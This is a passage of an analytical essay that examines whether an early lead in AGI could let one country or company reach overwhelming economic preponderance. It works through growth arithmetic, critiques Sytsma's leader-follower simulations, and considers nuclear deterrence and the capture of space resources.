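| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

A late response almost always fails when technological progress is self-reinforcing. In the runs that still reach a hundredfold gap, strong denial delays it by an average of 1.3 years. Strong denial usually works when λx is negative, though this result is based on only about 80 runs.

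Much of this contrast follows from the size of the policies. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while its values run up to 0.5, so technological progress remains self-reinforcing in most runs. A policy that lowered λx by 0.3 would look far more effective. Sytsma doesn't have, or claim to have, evidence on how much real export controls would change any of these numbers.

Some of the successes may also have only delayed a 100-fold gap. The median run with a negative λx takes about 14.5 years to reach 100-fold, so a six-year delay would push that past the end of the simulation, even if the gap was still widening.

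Sytsma concludes in the newsletter that an early, weak response beats a late, strong one. This best fits the runs with a positive λx, where strong denial that starts early prevents a hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time, and its success rate drops quickly as the gap widens. With a negative λx, the strength of denial matters a lot, but the timing of strong denial makes little difference across the earlier trigger points.

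It is also unclear how a follower would carry out full-stack denial. It would have to restrict supplies to a country five times as rich per person, and few countries control anything as hard to replace as China's rare earths or Dutch lithography machines. Under today's chip controls, the leader restricts the follower instead.

The simulations also use the term "decisive economic advantage" more loosely than Sytsma defines it. His full definition requires that the follower's feasible policies can't restore the balance in time, but the simulations count any run in which the equations make the gap grow. Given these results, if strong denial is feasible, more than nine tenths of the hundredfold gaps that arise without self-improving technology don't meet his definition.

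### Why half the runs do not mean a 50% chance

λx ranges from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely. Since 62.5% of that range is above zero, technology is self-reinforcing in about that share of the runs. All of those runs diverge, because λz is always negative and can't cancel the effect. The finding that most runs diverge therefore results largely from the endpoints Sytsma chose for the range.

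His results are more informative when split by the sign of λx. λx is positive in roughly 2,500 runs, and about 78% of those reach a hundredfold gap. It is negative in about 1,500 runs, of which only about 5% reach that gap and more than half converge. Someone who puts the chance of a positive λx at one in four should expect a hundredfold gap about 24% of the time, rather than the 51% found across all runs. At one in ten, the figure would be about 13%.

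Even if an intelligence explosion is highly likely, the follower could copy fast enough to keep the gap from growing while AI greatly speeds up research in both blocs. In that case, λx would be negative.

The upper limit of 0.5 comes from a calculation about software. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, who put recent software progress at the equivalent of doubling computing power every six months. That is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. Automating AI research might make progress three to six times as fast, and Sytsma takes four. He then assumes that only half of software progress matters for technology in general, and that the leader keeps only a quarter of the extra speed after the follower has copied what it can:

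0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

He rounds this down to 0.5. The quarter is a guess, and the result is proportional to it.

The larger difficulty is that the calculation gives a fixed speed, with the technology gap widening by about 0.5 a year however large it already is. But λx multiplies the gap, so the gap widens faster as it grows. The two agree only when the gap is 1, where the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Starting from a gap of 0.25, a steady widening of 0.5 a year would make the leader's technology about 190 times as good after ten years. With λx at 0.5 and no other terms, it would be about 13 quadrillion times as good.

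A steady speed belongs in φ, the head start, which never makes the equations diverge by itself. Still, λx could be positive, because AI that improves AI should make progress faster as it gets better. But this calculation doesn't show how large λx would be.

The model also keeps λx constant for 20 years, which doesn't match what researchers expect of a software explosion. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years. Such a burst looks more like a very large head start than 20 years of self-reinforcing technological progress. If software gains ran out after a year or two, λx could turn negative, and the rest of the run would depend on the flywheel and the hardware loop.

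The ranges for β and ρ also skew the results. Both run from 0 to 1 because no evidence narrows them, while λx and λz, when both are negative, are small numbers based on historical data. If hardware were plentiful and λx and λz were in the middle of their negative ranges, random draws of β and ρ would satisfy the flywheel condition about 85% of the time.

Sytsma tested the model's sensitivity by changing the main parameters of his illustrative cases by 20%, which almost never changed whether the lead grew. The outcomes in these cases therefore don't depend on exact parameter values, but he didn't test the choice of ranges or the form of the equations this way.

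### When catching up gets easier with distance

In the model, the follower closes the same fraction of the gap each year, however large the gap is. Sytsma notes that this fraction might rise as the gap grows, because there is more worth copying. He says in a footnote that this would make divergence less common, and that gaps that grow forever in the current model would instead settle at a very large but finite size.

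The effect needn't be very large to limit the lead. Take the earlier example with β and ρ at 0.3, and suppose that each unit of gap adds 0.1 to the rate at which the gap fades. After 20 years the leader would be about four times as rich as the follower, compared with 40 times in the original example, and its lead would eventually level off at about 7.4 times. If the extra fading were half as strong, the final gap would be about 55-fold. Nobody has measured how strong this extra fading is, and it could determine whether the leader's final advantage is overwhelming.

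Theft is one reason to expect catch-up to be stronger when the follower is far behind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a well-resourced state that can always steal a model's weights may always be able to catch up, if it is skilled enough to use them. One theft could close a wide gap in models as easily as a narrow one, though it would not supply any chips. But a follower that fell far enough behind might no longer understand what it was trying to copy, and the gap would then widen even faster than in the leader-follower model.

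*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also models a leader and a follower, but treats self-improvement and copying separately. The follower begins six months behind. Its research speeds up as its AI improves, as the leader's does, and copying closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap every month. Capability has an end point, so the gap can't grow without limit. In Sytsma's model, λx combines self-improvement and copying in one number, and the fastest copying closes about 2.5% of the technology gap a month. Separating copying from self-improvement would make it easier to see how fast it has to be to cancel a given amount of self-improvement.

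### What the model leaves out

The model has no trade in goods or services between the two blocs. Sytsma points out that if the leader sold products made with AI to the follower, both might gain, and the follower might have less reason to develop its own AI. Because both blocs make the same single good, the leader's prices can't fall as it produces more. If they could, a hundredfold lead in production would mean only about a 17-fold lead in income, using Acemoglu and Ventura's estimate of demand.

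The model also leaves out third countries, so a hundredfold lead over one rival doesn't show what share of world output the leader would have. If China were the follower, Europe and Japan might be growing nearly as fast as the leader.

In the model, both blocs save the same share of their income, and nobody moves between them. In reality, a follower that invested a larger share of its income than the leader, as China does compared with the United States, would close some of the gap. Migration might favour the leader if its higher incomes attracted skilled workers.

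The assumption that AI substitutes perfectly for people matters most for deployment. In an appendix, Sytsma lets AI and human labour be imperfect substitutes and finds that this weakens the effect of deployment while people still do much of the work. He adds that the weakening disappears as AI takes over. That is true if the two are fairly good substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution above one, but not if the elasticity is below one, as Jones and Tonetti assume for the tasks that make up an economy.

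Suppose the leader's AI supplies the labour of 100 people for every human worker, and the follower's supplies the labour of 10. If AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, the leader has 9.2 times as much effective labour per person as the follower. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, it has 7.0 times as much. With an elasticity of 0.5, it has only 1.09 times as much, because the supply of human labour limits both countries and the leader's extra AI adds little.

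Sytsma acknowledges most of these limits. Two economists reviewed the report for RAND, including Anton Korinek, whose work on growth under AGI the model draws on. No outside critic seems to have published a detailed reply yet.

The closest thing to one comes from two of his colleagues at RAND, who don't discuss the model itself. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is itself dangerous, because it drives an all-out race. In the podcast episode *RAND's AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger says that such expectations make countries behave unpredictably and invite misunderstandings.

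## How long would overwhelming preponderance take?

How long a faster-growing country would take to make its rivals negligible depends mostly on whether their growth eventually speeds up too.

### If rivals never speed up

Call the leader's share of world output s. Its output is then s/(1 − s) times everyone else's, so a country with a 25% share produces one unit for every three that other countries produce. If the leader's growth rate stays higher than theirs by d, this ratio is multiplied by e^(dt) after t years. The time the leader needs to go from a share of s₀ to a share of s₁ is therefore

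years = [ln(s₁/(1 − s₁)) − ln(s₀/(1 − s₀))] / d

Here d is the gap between continuously compounded growth rates, so a gap of 0.25 raises the ratio by about 28% a year.

A country that starts with 25% of world output has to increase its output relative to everyone else's 3-fold to reach 50%, 27-fold to reach 90%, and 297-fold to reach 99%.

| d | Leader's growth if others grow at 3% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Years to 99% |
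|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5% a year | 55 | 165 | 285 |
| 0.10 | 14% a year | 11 | 33 | 57 |
| 0.25 | 32% a year | 4.4 | 13 | 23 |
| 0.69 | 106% a year | 1.6 | 4.8 | 8.2 |

The bottom row also applies to a leader that doubles its output every year while the others don't grow at all. The top row is close to America's growth advantage between 1820 and 1950, and at that pace even 90% would take more than 150 years to reach. To reach preponderance within a couple of decades, the leader would have to grow at or above the explosive threshold of 30% a year.

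The last few percentage points take the longest. Going from 50% to 90% of world output requires a ninefold gain in the leader's output relative to the rest of the world's, and going from 90% to 99% requires a further elevenfold gain. If d were 0.25 and the advantage disappeared after ten years, the leader's share would stay at about 80%.

The starting share matters less than the growth advantage. At purchasing power parity, the United States starts at 14% instead of 25%, which adds only about three years to each time in the 0.25 row. With the same growth advantage, a bloc that starts at 60% would reach 90% in about seven years and 99% in about 17.

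These times assume that the leader can keep growing until it is enormous. In the 0.25 row, with other countries growing at 3%, its economy would be about 40 times its original size when it reached 90% of world output, and almost 600 times at 99%. Binder calculates that quadrupling the world's economy with present methods would use up most of its recoverable oil. A leader could run into limits on energy or materials well before it reached 99%.

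The table also counts production at the original prices. If the leader's export prices fell as Acemoglu and Ventura estimate, its share of world *income* would rise more slowly, and every time in the table would be about 1.6 times as long. At an advantage of 0.25, the leader would need about 21 years to receive 90% of world income.

### If rivals follow after a delay

Now suppose that rivals get the same technology L years after the leader and then grow just as fast. If the leader and a rival would otherwise be the same size, and both grow at a continuous rate g, the leader's output is

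e^(gL)

times the rival's. This ratio doesn't depend on how long they have been growing. If output doubles every year and the rival is four months behind, the leader is 1.26 times as large, and it will still be 1.26 times as large a century later.

The same arithmetic applies whether the leader's growth advantage lasts indefinitely or only until its rivals match its growth rate. The table shows what share of world output a leader that starts with 25% would reach if all other countries did not grow during the delay and then grew at the leader's rate.

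| Delay | Output doubles every 4 years | Every year | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 26% | 30% | 46% | 84% |
| 1 year | 28% | 40% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 2 years | 32% | 57% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 5 years | 44% | 91% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If growth keeps accelerating on the same path, the leader's share moves from left to right along a row, so a short delay that matters little at first can matter a great deal later.

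To build a hundredfold lead over an otherwise equal rival that is one year behind, a country would have to double its output about every 55 days. If the rival were four months behind, output would have to double every 18 days. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a robot economy would take around a year to double for the first time, and in Binder's model of the transition, the American economy takes more than four years to double. Unless growth became far faster than in either estimate, a lead of less than a year, like the present American lead in AI models, would barely change the leading country's share of world output.

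But the relevant delay is in output, and it could be much longer than the delay in AI. A rival with models eight months behind the leader's might be five years behind in production if it couldn't get chips, though one with more factories might not fall behind at all.

### Which case do the forecasts assume?

Davidson's basic argument assumes that a rival stays a fixed number of years behind the leader while growth keeps accelerating. In a footnote to his essay for Forethought, he imagines a leader whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's. At today's growth rate of 3%, the rival needs about 14 years to reach the leader's present size. If output eventually doubles every two years and the rival is still 14 years behind, the leader's economy is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

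Most of that result comes from the 14 years, which reflect the difference in size, not who got AGI first. If the rival could cut the delay to one year by copying, the leader would be only 1.4 times as large at the same growth rate. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends heavily on blocking the spread of technology.

Kokotajlo assumes a much shorter delay and much faster progress. He has argued that if progress were 100 times as fast as normal, a lead of six months would be like a military lead of 50 years. But 50 years of growth at 3% makes an economy only 4.4 times as large. A country that began with 25% of world output would end up with about 59%, enough to pass Davidson's threshold of one half but far too little to make the rest of the world's output negligible.

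He also thinks a country as small as Israel might outgrow the world with a six-month lead. A country that started with 1% of world output would reach only about 4% by this arithmetic, so his claim requires output to grow far more than 100 times as fast as today. He expects superintelligent AI to invent new kinds of factories, perhaps including microscopic machines that copy themselves, and gives at least a 5% chance that it could do this within three months. His point about weapons doesn't depend on such extreme growth, since a country could have far better weapons than its rivals without a far larger economy.

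Aschenbrenner's prediction fits a case where rivals' growth never speeds up. If the leader grew at 30% a year for ten years while other countries grew at 3%, its share would rise from 25% to about 77%, which is roughly what he means by trouncing them. But he also describes rivals that are only months behind. If a rival started growing at 30% six months after the leader, the leader would be about 14% larger than an otherwise equal rival. He needs to explain why a lag of months would keep a country from growing faster for years.

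In the runs of Sytsma's model that diverge, the follower copies too slowly to reach the leader's growth path, so the leader's growth advantage keeps increasing. The model doesn't assume a fixed delay, so someone who expects rivals to reach the same technology a year or two later should give more weight to the runs in which the gap closes.

### How long do the published forecasts give?

Sytsma uses DEA-100, a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, as a benchmark. This corresponds to an advantage of 0.23 in the formula above, or about 26% a year. A country that started with 25% of world output and gained on everyone at this rate would reach 90% in about 14 years and 99% in about 25.

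In Sytsma's runs where technology improves itself, the leader takes about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap. To reach it in exactly ten years, the leader would have to gain 58% a year on the follower. If the follower grew at 3% a year, the leader would have to grow at 63%, about twice the explosive threshold. The ten-year average understates how long a leader would typically need, because it leaves out every run that hadn't reached a hundredfold gap by year 20.

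Sytsma's timeline starts when AGI is already good enough to replace workers, and his equations leave out the years it takes to build the first mines, power plants and robot factories. Binder's model gives growth of 17% a year for the first four years of that transition. If the United States grew at that rate and other countries grew at 3%, the American share would rise only from 25% to about 36% in those four years. The leader would probably spend several years in this slower phase before it could gain 58% a year.

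The shortest published estimate is nine months, for a company rather than a country. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson asks whether one AI company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its own research before anyone else, then buying most of the world's AI chips or persuading the government to favour it.

The company would then need more machines, factories and other physical capital than everyone else combined. Buying half of the world's $400 trillion stock would take far too long, so Davidson supposes the company gets $1 trillion of capital that can copy itself, and has nine months left before a competitor develops comparable AI. If the capital doubles every month, it would grow to $512 trillion in that time.

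The deadline matters because producers learn by building. Davidson reasons that if the rest of the world still has more capital than the company when it gets equally good AI, it will build more machines in the next doubling and so learn more about building them. Its capital would then start to grow faster than the company's, and the company would lose its chance to overtake it.

This example depends on the doubling time. If the capital doubled once a year, which is about what Davidson expects soon after AGI, the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months, less than half a percent of the world's stock. It would need more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything. If production sped up with experience, and the doubling time halved with every three doublings, the company could start with a doubling time of about 2.4 months and still reach $400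 trillion in nine months.

Davidson at first thought a company would probably not achieve this. He later decided he should have considered the AI that exists at the end of a software intelligence explosion, which would be much more capable than the first AGI and might design factories that grow faster. In his revised version, the company has a six-month lead and about $250 billion of capital, which doubles in a month at first and then faster. He now finds success more plausible but would still bet against it.

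A country would have an easier task than the company. If the United States has a quarter of the world's capital, as it has a quarter of output, it needs to triple its stock to match everyone else's. To do that in nine months, it would need a doubling time of less than six months. That is much faster than any estimate for the first years after AGI, but the company would need to grow more than five times as fast as that.

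### What share would make a rival negligible?

Davidson mentions shares of more than 50%, 90% and 99% at different points in his essay. With more than 50%, the leader can in theory outgrow everyone else without trading with them. He is unsure whether the spread of technology would keep the United States or its bloc below 90%. In the basic argument, the leader's share eventually passes 99% if nothing stops it.

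One way to compare these thresholds is by the share of its output the leader would have to spend to match the rest of the world's entire output.

| Leader's share of world output | Leader's output relative to everyone else's | Part of its output needed to match theirs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | equal | 100% |
| 90% | 9 times | 11% |
| 99% | 99 times | 1% |

Sytsma uses a similar comparison to explain why he chose a hundredfold gap. At that gap, a leader that spent 10% of its income on chips, data centres and power for AI would spend as much in one year as the follower produces in ten.

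The comparison uses the top of Sytsma's range for AI spending, 10% of output, which he likens to wartime mobilisation. At today's level of about 0.3%, a leader with a hundredfold advantage would spend about 30% of the follower's output a year, which the follower would find very hard to match, but not impossible. The comparison also assumes that both populations are the same size. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if US output per person were a hundred times China's, total US output would be about 25 times China's. Spending 10% of it would then equal two and a half years of Chinese output, not ten.

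For conventional military power, around 90% of world output may be a more useful threshold. Suppose the leader spends 3% of its output on its armed forces while everyone else, feeling threatened, spends 10%. At a 50% share, the others together outspend the leader by more than three to one. At 90%, the leader outspends them by almost three to one, and at 99% by about thirty to one.

Rivals might not act together, though. If the American share of world output rose to 50% at market exchange rates and China kept its present share of the rest, the American economy would be more than four times the size of China's. China might then struggle to compete without help, long before the United States had overwhelming preponderance over the whole world.

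### North Korea's 0.03%

North Korea shows that a country's share of world output can be a poor guide to whether it can be forced to obey. The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026) reports an estimate by the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, that North Korea's national income was 48.5 trillion won in 2025, or about $34 billion. That is about 0.03% of world output. The American economy is more than 900 times the size of North Korea's.

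The estimate is rough. North Korea hasn't published regular national accounts since the 1960s, so the Bank of Korea values the country's production at South Korean prices. In *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China Drive North Korea’s Economic Recovery*, Jones advises readers to treat the figures with skepticism. But even if the true output were three times as high, it would still be less than 0.1% of the world's.

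North Korea has nevertheless built a nuclear arsenal. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, estimates that the country has assembled about 60 warheads and has enough material for at least 30 more, according to the German broadcaster DW. Those 60 are about half a percent of the 12,187 warheads that SIPRI (2026) counts worldwide. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, believes this small arsenal has been enough to deter the United States.

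South Korea's national income is 56 times North Korea's, so it produces about 98% of the two countries' combined output. That is close to the 99% at which Davidson expects economic dominance, yet South Korea cannot dictate to North Korea. South Korea has no nuclear weapons of its own, but the United States, which has them, hasn't been able to dictate to North Korea either.

If one country reached 99% of world output, the other countries would together still have more than 30 times North Korea's present share. At 99.9%, they would have more than three times its share. North Korea already deters the United States, and none of the thresholds in these forecasts would make the other nuclear powers' combined share of world output as small as North Korea's.

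In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the usual view among nuclear theorists. Nuclear-armed countries can still pressure one another and may even go to war, but these contests depend less on which side has the larger economy than on which is willing to run greater risks. On this view, increasing its share of world output from 90% to 99% would give the leader little extra power over a nuclear-armed rival.

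One weakness of the comparison with North Korea is that North Korea has powerful partners. China accounts for 98% of its official trade, and Russia supplies it with food, oil and weapons technology. If one country produced 99% of everything, a small state could find no partner as large as China or Russia unless the leading country chose to help it.

The other weakness is that nuclear weapons deter only if enough of them would survive an attack. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could undermine their ability to survive. Davidson accepts that his essay should have dealt with deterrence, but he expects a country with such an enormous economic lead to develop technology that could eventually disable its rivals' arsenals. If he is right, the leader's power would come from that technology, and its share of output would matter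 mainly because it helped pay for it. A country might also develop the technology while its share was still modest, or reach a 99% share without developing it.

"Negligible" can therefore mean several things. A rival with 1% of world output would probably be negligible as a market, a buyer of scarce minerals and a conventional military power, but it might still be able to destroy the leader's cities.

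### What could rivals do in the meantime?

At an advantage of 0.25, rivals would have more than four years before the leader reached half of world output, and 13 before it reached 90%. Joining the faster path sooner would help them most. If output doubles every year, cutting their delay from two years to one reduces the leader's final share from 57% to 40%. They could buy, copy or steal the technology, and trade more with one another.

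Follower countries could also try to slow the leader down, but how much warning they get depends on how the gap grows. Sytsma's simulated followers respond once the leader is five times as rich. If the gap then grows by a steady 26% a year, it takes another 13 years to reach a hundredfold. In his model, however, the *logarithm* of the gap grows exponentially. At a continuous rate of 0.1 a year, the gap takes about ten and a half years to go from fivefold to a hundredfold. At 0.5, the top of his range for self-improving technology, it takes about two.

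A longer warning makes a response more effective in the model as well. When technology doesn't improve itself, strong restrictions on research and hardware leave the leader less than 50 times as rich at year 20 in about 86% of the runs that would otherwise have reached 100-fold. In the runs that still reach 100-fold, the restrictions delay it by almost seven years on average. When technology does improve itself, the same restrictions keep the leader below 50-fold in only 8% of runs.

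Nuclear-armed rivals could also make their arsenals harder to destroy, which doesn't require keeping up economically. All nine nuclear powers continued to modernise their forces in 2025, according to SIPRI, and DW describes China as doing so faster than any other country. In a March 2026 speech that Jones quotes, Kim Jong Un said North Korea's development strategy had given priority to security and nuclear forces. Governments that expected to become economically negligible would have good reason to give them the same priority.

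Other countries might also attack or sabotage the leader while they were still strong enough to do serious damage. Davidson sets this possibility aside, so his argument shows only what might happen if they let the leader keep growing. A country that needed 13 years to reach 90% would have to be left alone for most of that time. A leader that could reach 90% in months would give its rivals much less time to act, but it would need doubling times of weeks, and nobody has shown that factories can copy themselves that fast.

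## Could a temporary economic lead be made permanent?

A country that reached 90% of world output might not stay there. Its lead would come from faster technical progress, and if technology has limits, the leader would reach them first and slow down while its rivals were still catching up. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson suggests that the leader could avoid this by taking resources that nobody yet controls while it is still ahead, such as the high seas and above all solar energy in space. He calls this the Grabbing New Resources Argument.

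### How a lead could fade

A leader that doubles its output every year, with its rivals five years behind, would go from 25% of world output to about 91% in those five years. If it then reached the limits of technology and stopped growing, its rivals would reach them five years later, and its share would fall back to 25%. But if the rivals grew only 3% a year, they would need almost 120 years to catch up, so a temporary lead could last several generations.

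Copying also gets easier once technology reaches its limit. Kokotajlo expects the leader to make its products obsolete before foreigners can copy them, but when technology stops improving, even a slow copier eventually catches up. Sytsma's equations put no limit on technology, which is why the gaps in his diverging runs never close.

The leader might end up with a smaller share of world output than it started with. If every country had the same technology, each country's output would depend on how much energy, land and minerals it controlled. The United States has about 6% of the world's land but produces 26% of the world's output at market exchange rates. It could buy or rent resources abroad, but foreign governments would have a say in the terms.

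### How much energy is out there?

Davidson writes in his summary that less than a billionth of the sun's energy hits the Earth. This is easy to check. Sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions, so by the time it reaches the Earth's distance, d, it covers a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth, with radius r, blocks a disc with an area of πr². The fraction it catches is

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

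With r at 6,371 km and d at 149.6 million km, this comes to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion, so the summary is right. Later in the essay, Davidson rounds the fraction to one billionth and infers that using all the sun's energy could raise output a billionfold, if raw materials weren't a bottleneck. Energy would increase by about twice that factor.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people use 0.01% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. If so, energy use could double about 13 times before it matched all of that energy, and another 31 times before it matched the sun's total output.

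Thirteen doublings is a lot, since a country needs only about eight to go from 25% of world output to 99% if other economies don't grow. In a comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum post about who might come to control the solar system, Davidson guesses that growth on Earth alone could give one country a decisive strategic advantage. If he is right, space would matter more for keeping a lead than for gaining one.

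### Keeping a share and raising it

The more modest of Davidson's two claims about space is that a leader could make its existing share of world output permanent by taking space resources in proportion to that share. Space has so much more energy than the Earth that whoever controls it would control nearly all the world's potential output, even if rivals caught up on Earth.

The bolder claim is that the leader could increase its share, but only if arriving first or being stronger let it take a disproportionate share of new resources. Davidson asks whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system's resources. He thinks it is plausible but doesn't try to settle the question.

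A head start in space is one way a temporary lead could become permanent. Suppose each side invests in space in proportion to its output, and its factories there build more factories until they run out of material. If the leader's factories have already doubled twice when its rivals begin, the leader has four times as many as it would have had with an equal start. It keeps that advantage if everyone then grows at the same rate. The table shows the leader's final share, assuming it began with 25% of world output before AGI and would return to 25% if nobody used space.

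| What happens in space | Leader with 60% of output | Leader with 90% of output |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it, and rivals catch up on Earth | 25% | 25% |
| Everyone starts together, in proportion to output | 60% | 90% |
| Leader starts two doublings earlier | 86% | 97% |
| Leader starts six doublings earlier | 99% | 99.8% |

A country with a head start in space would take most of the material there before its rivals arrived. Its lead would be permanent only if they couldn't then take that material from it. On Earth, the same head start would disappear once the leader reached the limits to growth and its rivals caught up.

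The shares also depend on countries dividing space by economic strength. If a treaty divided it by population, the United States would get about 4%, however large its economic lead was.

### Does the first factory win?

*3 stages of competition for the long term future* makes the most detailed case for a first-mover advantage. The case concerns a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar panels orbiting the sun. Robots would mine asteroids, turn the material into panels and use the electricity to mine more. Even a thousandth of the sun's output is about two million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

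In a plan that Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg published in 2013, robots mine 99% of the building material in the last four years of a 31-year project. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimates that after four years of this kind of growth, the first mover would have 80 times its initial area of panels. A rival that noticed only then would have to spend $40 billion to match what the first mover had built from an initial investment of $500 million.

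The post's author expects a full swarm to take more than 20 years but less than 60, but concedes that this is a subjective opinion. A commenter replied that it could be much faster, because a colony weighing a million tonnes that doubled every month could take apart all of Mercury in about four years. At that speed, a head start of six months would be enough to reach the 99% in the table's last row.

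The same commenter gave the best reason to doubt that anyone would get such a head start. If factories could copy themselves in space, they could do so on Earth too, and every country with the technology would be racing to use it. Waiting a year would be like the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. The author replied that even a weaker country could gain a lead in space while its rivals concentrated on Earth.

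The first mover might also try to hide its work. Thin panels turned edge-on are hard to see from Earth, and a company could claim that its panels were only powering a mine. The author thinks this has only about a 20% chance of working, and even then not for long. Another commenter objected that developing the technology would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide. This objection seems right for the next few years, but it would weaken once AI did most of the research.

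Being first wouldn't necessarily secure a country's access to sunlight, either. Panels closer to the sun shade the ones behind them, so a latecomer with more heat-resistant panels could take energy from the first mover, though panels can only get so close before they melt or cost too much to cool. An early swarm of panels might also be hard to defend, since the author expects fights between spacecraft to favour the attacker.

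### Who can reach space?

Launch capacity is already far more concentrated than world output. *SpaceX and the economics of space* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports that SpaceX launched more than 80% of the mass that reached orbit in 2025. In a podcast episode announced in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter in November 2026, Davidson and former Forethought researcher Avi Parrack discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying.

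If countries sent factories into space in proportion to their launch capacity, and the factories then multiplied equally fast, a country with 99% of launch capacity would take 99% of the solar system, whatever its share of world output. This is probably the most realistic way for a leader with 60% of output to get a much larger share of space.

But rockets would only be needed to launch the first factories, which could then build more from material on asteroids or the Moon. A rival with 1% of launches would start less than seven doublings behind, and could make up the difference by starting earlier or building more rockets. China has the experience to do so. The investment firm a16z counted 14 organisations that launched more than one orbital rocket in 2025, of which six were Chinese and four were American.

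A leader that wanted to stay ahead would therefore have to stop others from launching. It could try to fill Earth's orbit with debris after leaving. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) finds that this would be difficult. At present, debris would destroy about one in two million rockets passing through low orbit. Even in a severe chain reaction of accidental collisions, about 78% of launches would get through.

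The study's author is somewhat more concerned that someone might deliberately launch huge quantities of fine debris. But he estimates that even accidental debris would make conventional launches unfeasible if it reached about a million tonnes in the worst mix of sizes and altitudes, compared with the nearly 15,000 tonnes of human-made objects in orbit today. As debris accumulated, the chance of a successful launch would fall suddenly. In a discussion of *Could space debris block access to outer space*, he calculates that if rockets hit seven lethal pieces on average, a country would need about 1,000 launches for an even chance of getting one through, and more than two million if they hit 15.

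However, the calculation assumes that rockets are no better protected than today's. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* points out that rockets carry little shielding today because collisions are so rare, and that adding more would be costly but manageable. The author now thinks debris matters much less for grand strategy than he first thought, but he still worries about other ways to block access to space, such as a dense grid of satellites that shoot down rockets with lasers or interceptors.

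Armed satellites look like the more serious threat. Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* warns that a few states could use them to deny others access to space, as dominant naval powers once controlled sea routes. According to Forethought, Parrack and Davidson discuss how rivals might respond, including by jamming, hacking, firing lasers from the ground and striking launch sites. Shooting down other countries' rockets could also start a war.

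### What does the law forbid?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from appropriating outer space, whether by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". A government therefore can't lawfully claim an asteroid or part of the Moon as its own.

Companies have more legal freedom than countries do. Arena Magazine's *An American Moon Economy* explains that since 2015 American law has let private firms own and sell the resources they extract in space. Several other governments have passed laws that allow private extraction, according to the Stimson Center's *The booming wild west space economy faces a rules deficit*. Some lawyers argue that the treaty forbids this too. If it doesn't, a company could mine an entire asteroid, and owning the extracted material would then differ little from owning the asteroid.

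Sunlight is an even harder case. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that building a Dyson swarm is legal today, since NASA's Parker Solar Probe already collects energy in orbit around the sun and nobody has objected. The probe is a weak precedent because it leaves the sunlight available to everyone else. A swarm that caught most of that light would look a lot like appropriation by use.

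The United States and China are also unlikely to agree on space law soon. ChinaTalk's *Race for Space Law* describes how, when negotiations at the United Nations fail, the United States makes agreements with its partners, while China turns to joint projects such as its planned lunar research station. Each might end up recognising only its own side's claims. A treaty without enforcement wouldn't stop a country with 90% of world output, but it would give other countries grounds to object while the leader was still weak enough for their objections to influence it.

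### Would rivals let it happen?

Other countries have a strong reason to act early. Davidson notes that they might refuse to let the United States take everything if they expected it to become strong enough to dominate them. He suggests that the United States could commit to respecting their sovereignty, but the commitment would have to be extremely credible, because those countries would be giving up any chance of enforcing it later.

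Other countries' ability to resist being shut out of space depends on how far behind they already are. If a leader with 60% of world output spent 2% of its output on space, the others could match that by spending 3% of theirs. If the leader had 90%, they would have to spend 18%. So a leader could exclude others most easily when it already produced nearly all of the world's output. A leader at 60% would gain far more from excluding them, but they could afford to match its spending.

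Rivals might also try to buy what they needed. Davidson argued in his exchange with Kokotajlo that rich companies and governments could buy AI and new physical technology, then settle space themselves. Kokotajlo replied that the leading company would refuse to sell anything that could help a customer compete for the stars. Once its robots could supply their own materials and labour, customers' money would be almost worthless to it.

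Kokotajlo's answer is convincing if there is only one seller. If a second company were six months behind, it could sell rivals what the leader wouldn't, so they would start late rather than be shut out. The earlier disagreement about how long a monopoly on the best AI could last also matters here, and the stakes are higher because a rival that missed its chance in space might never get another.

Governments could avoid the race by agreeing beforehand on how to divide space. *How to make the future better* calls for work on space governance partly because space resources could let one country or company turn a temporary technological advantage into permanent material superiority. But even an equal division might not last. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* criticises a scenario from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* in which people hold permanent property rights in space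 and the wealthy buy up others' galaxies. It argues that this happens only because owners can trade their claims for assets on Earth, and that a different design could prevent it. Similarly, a leading country with 90% of world income might not need to exclude other countries from space if it could buy their claims.
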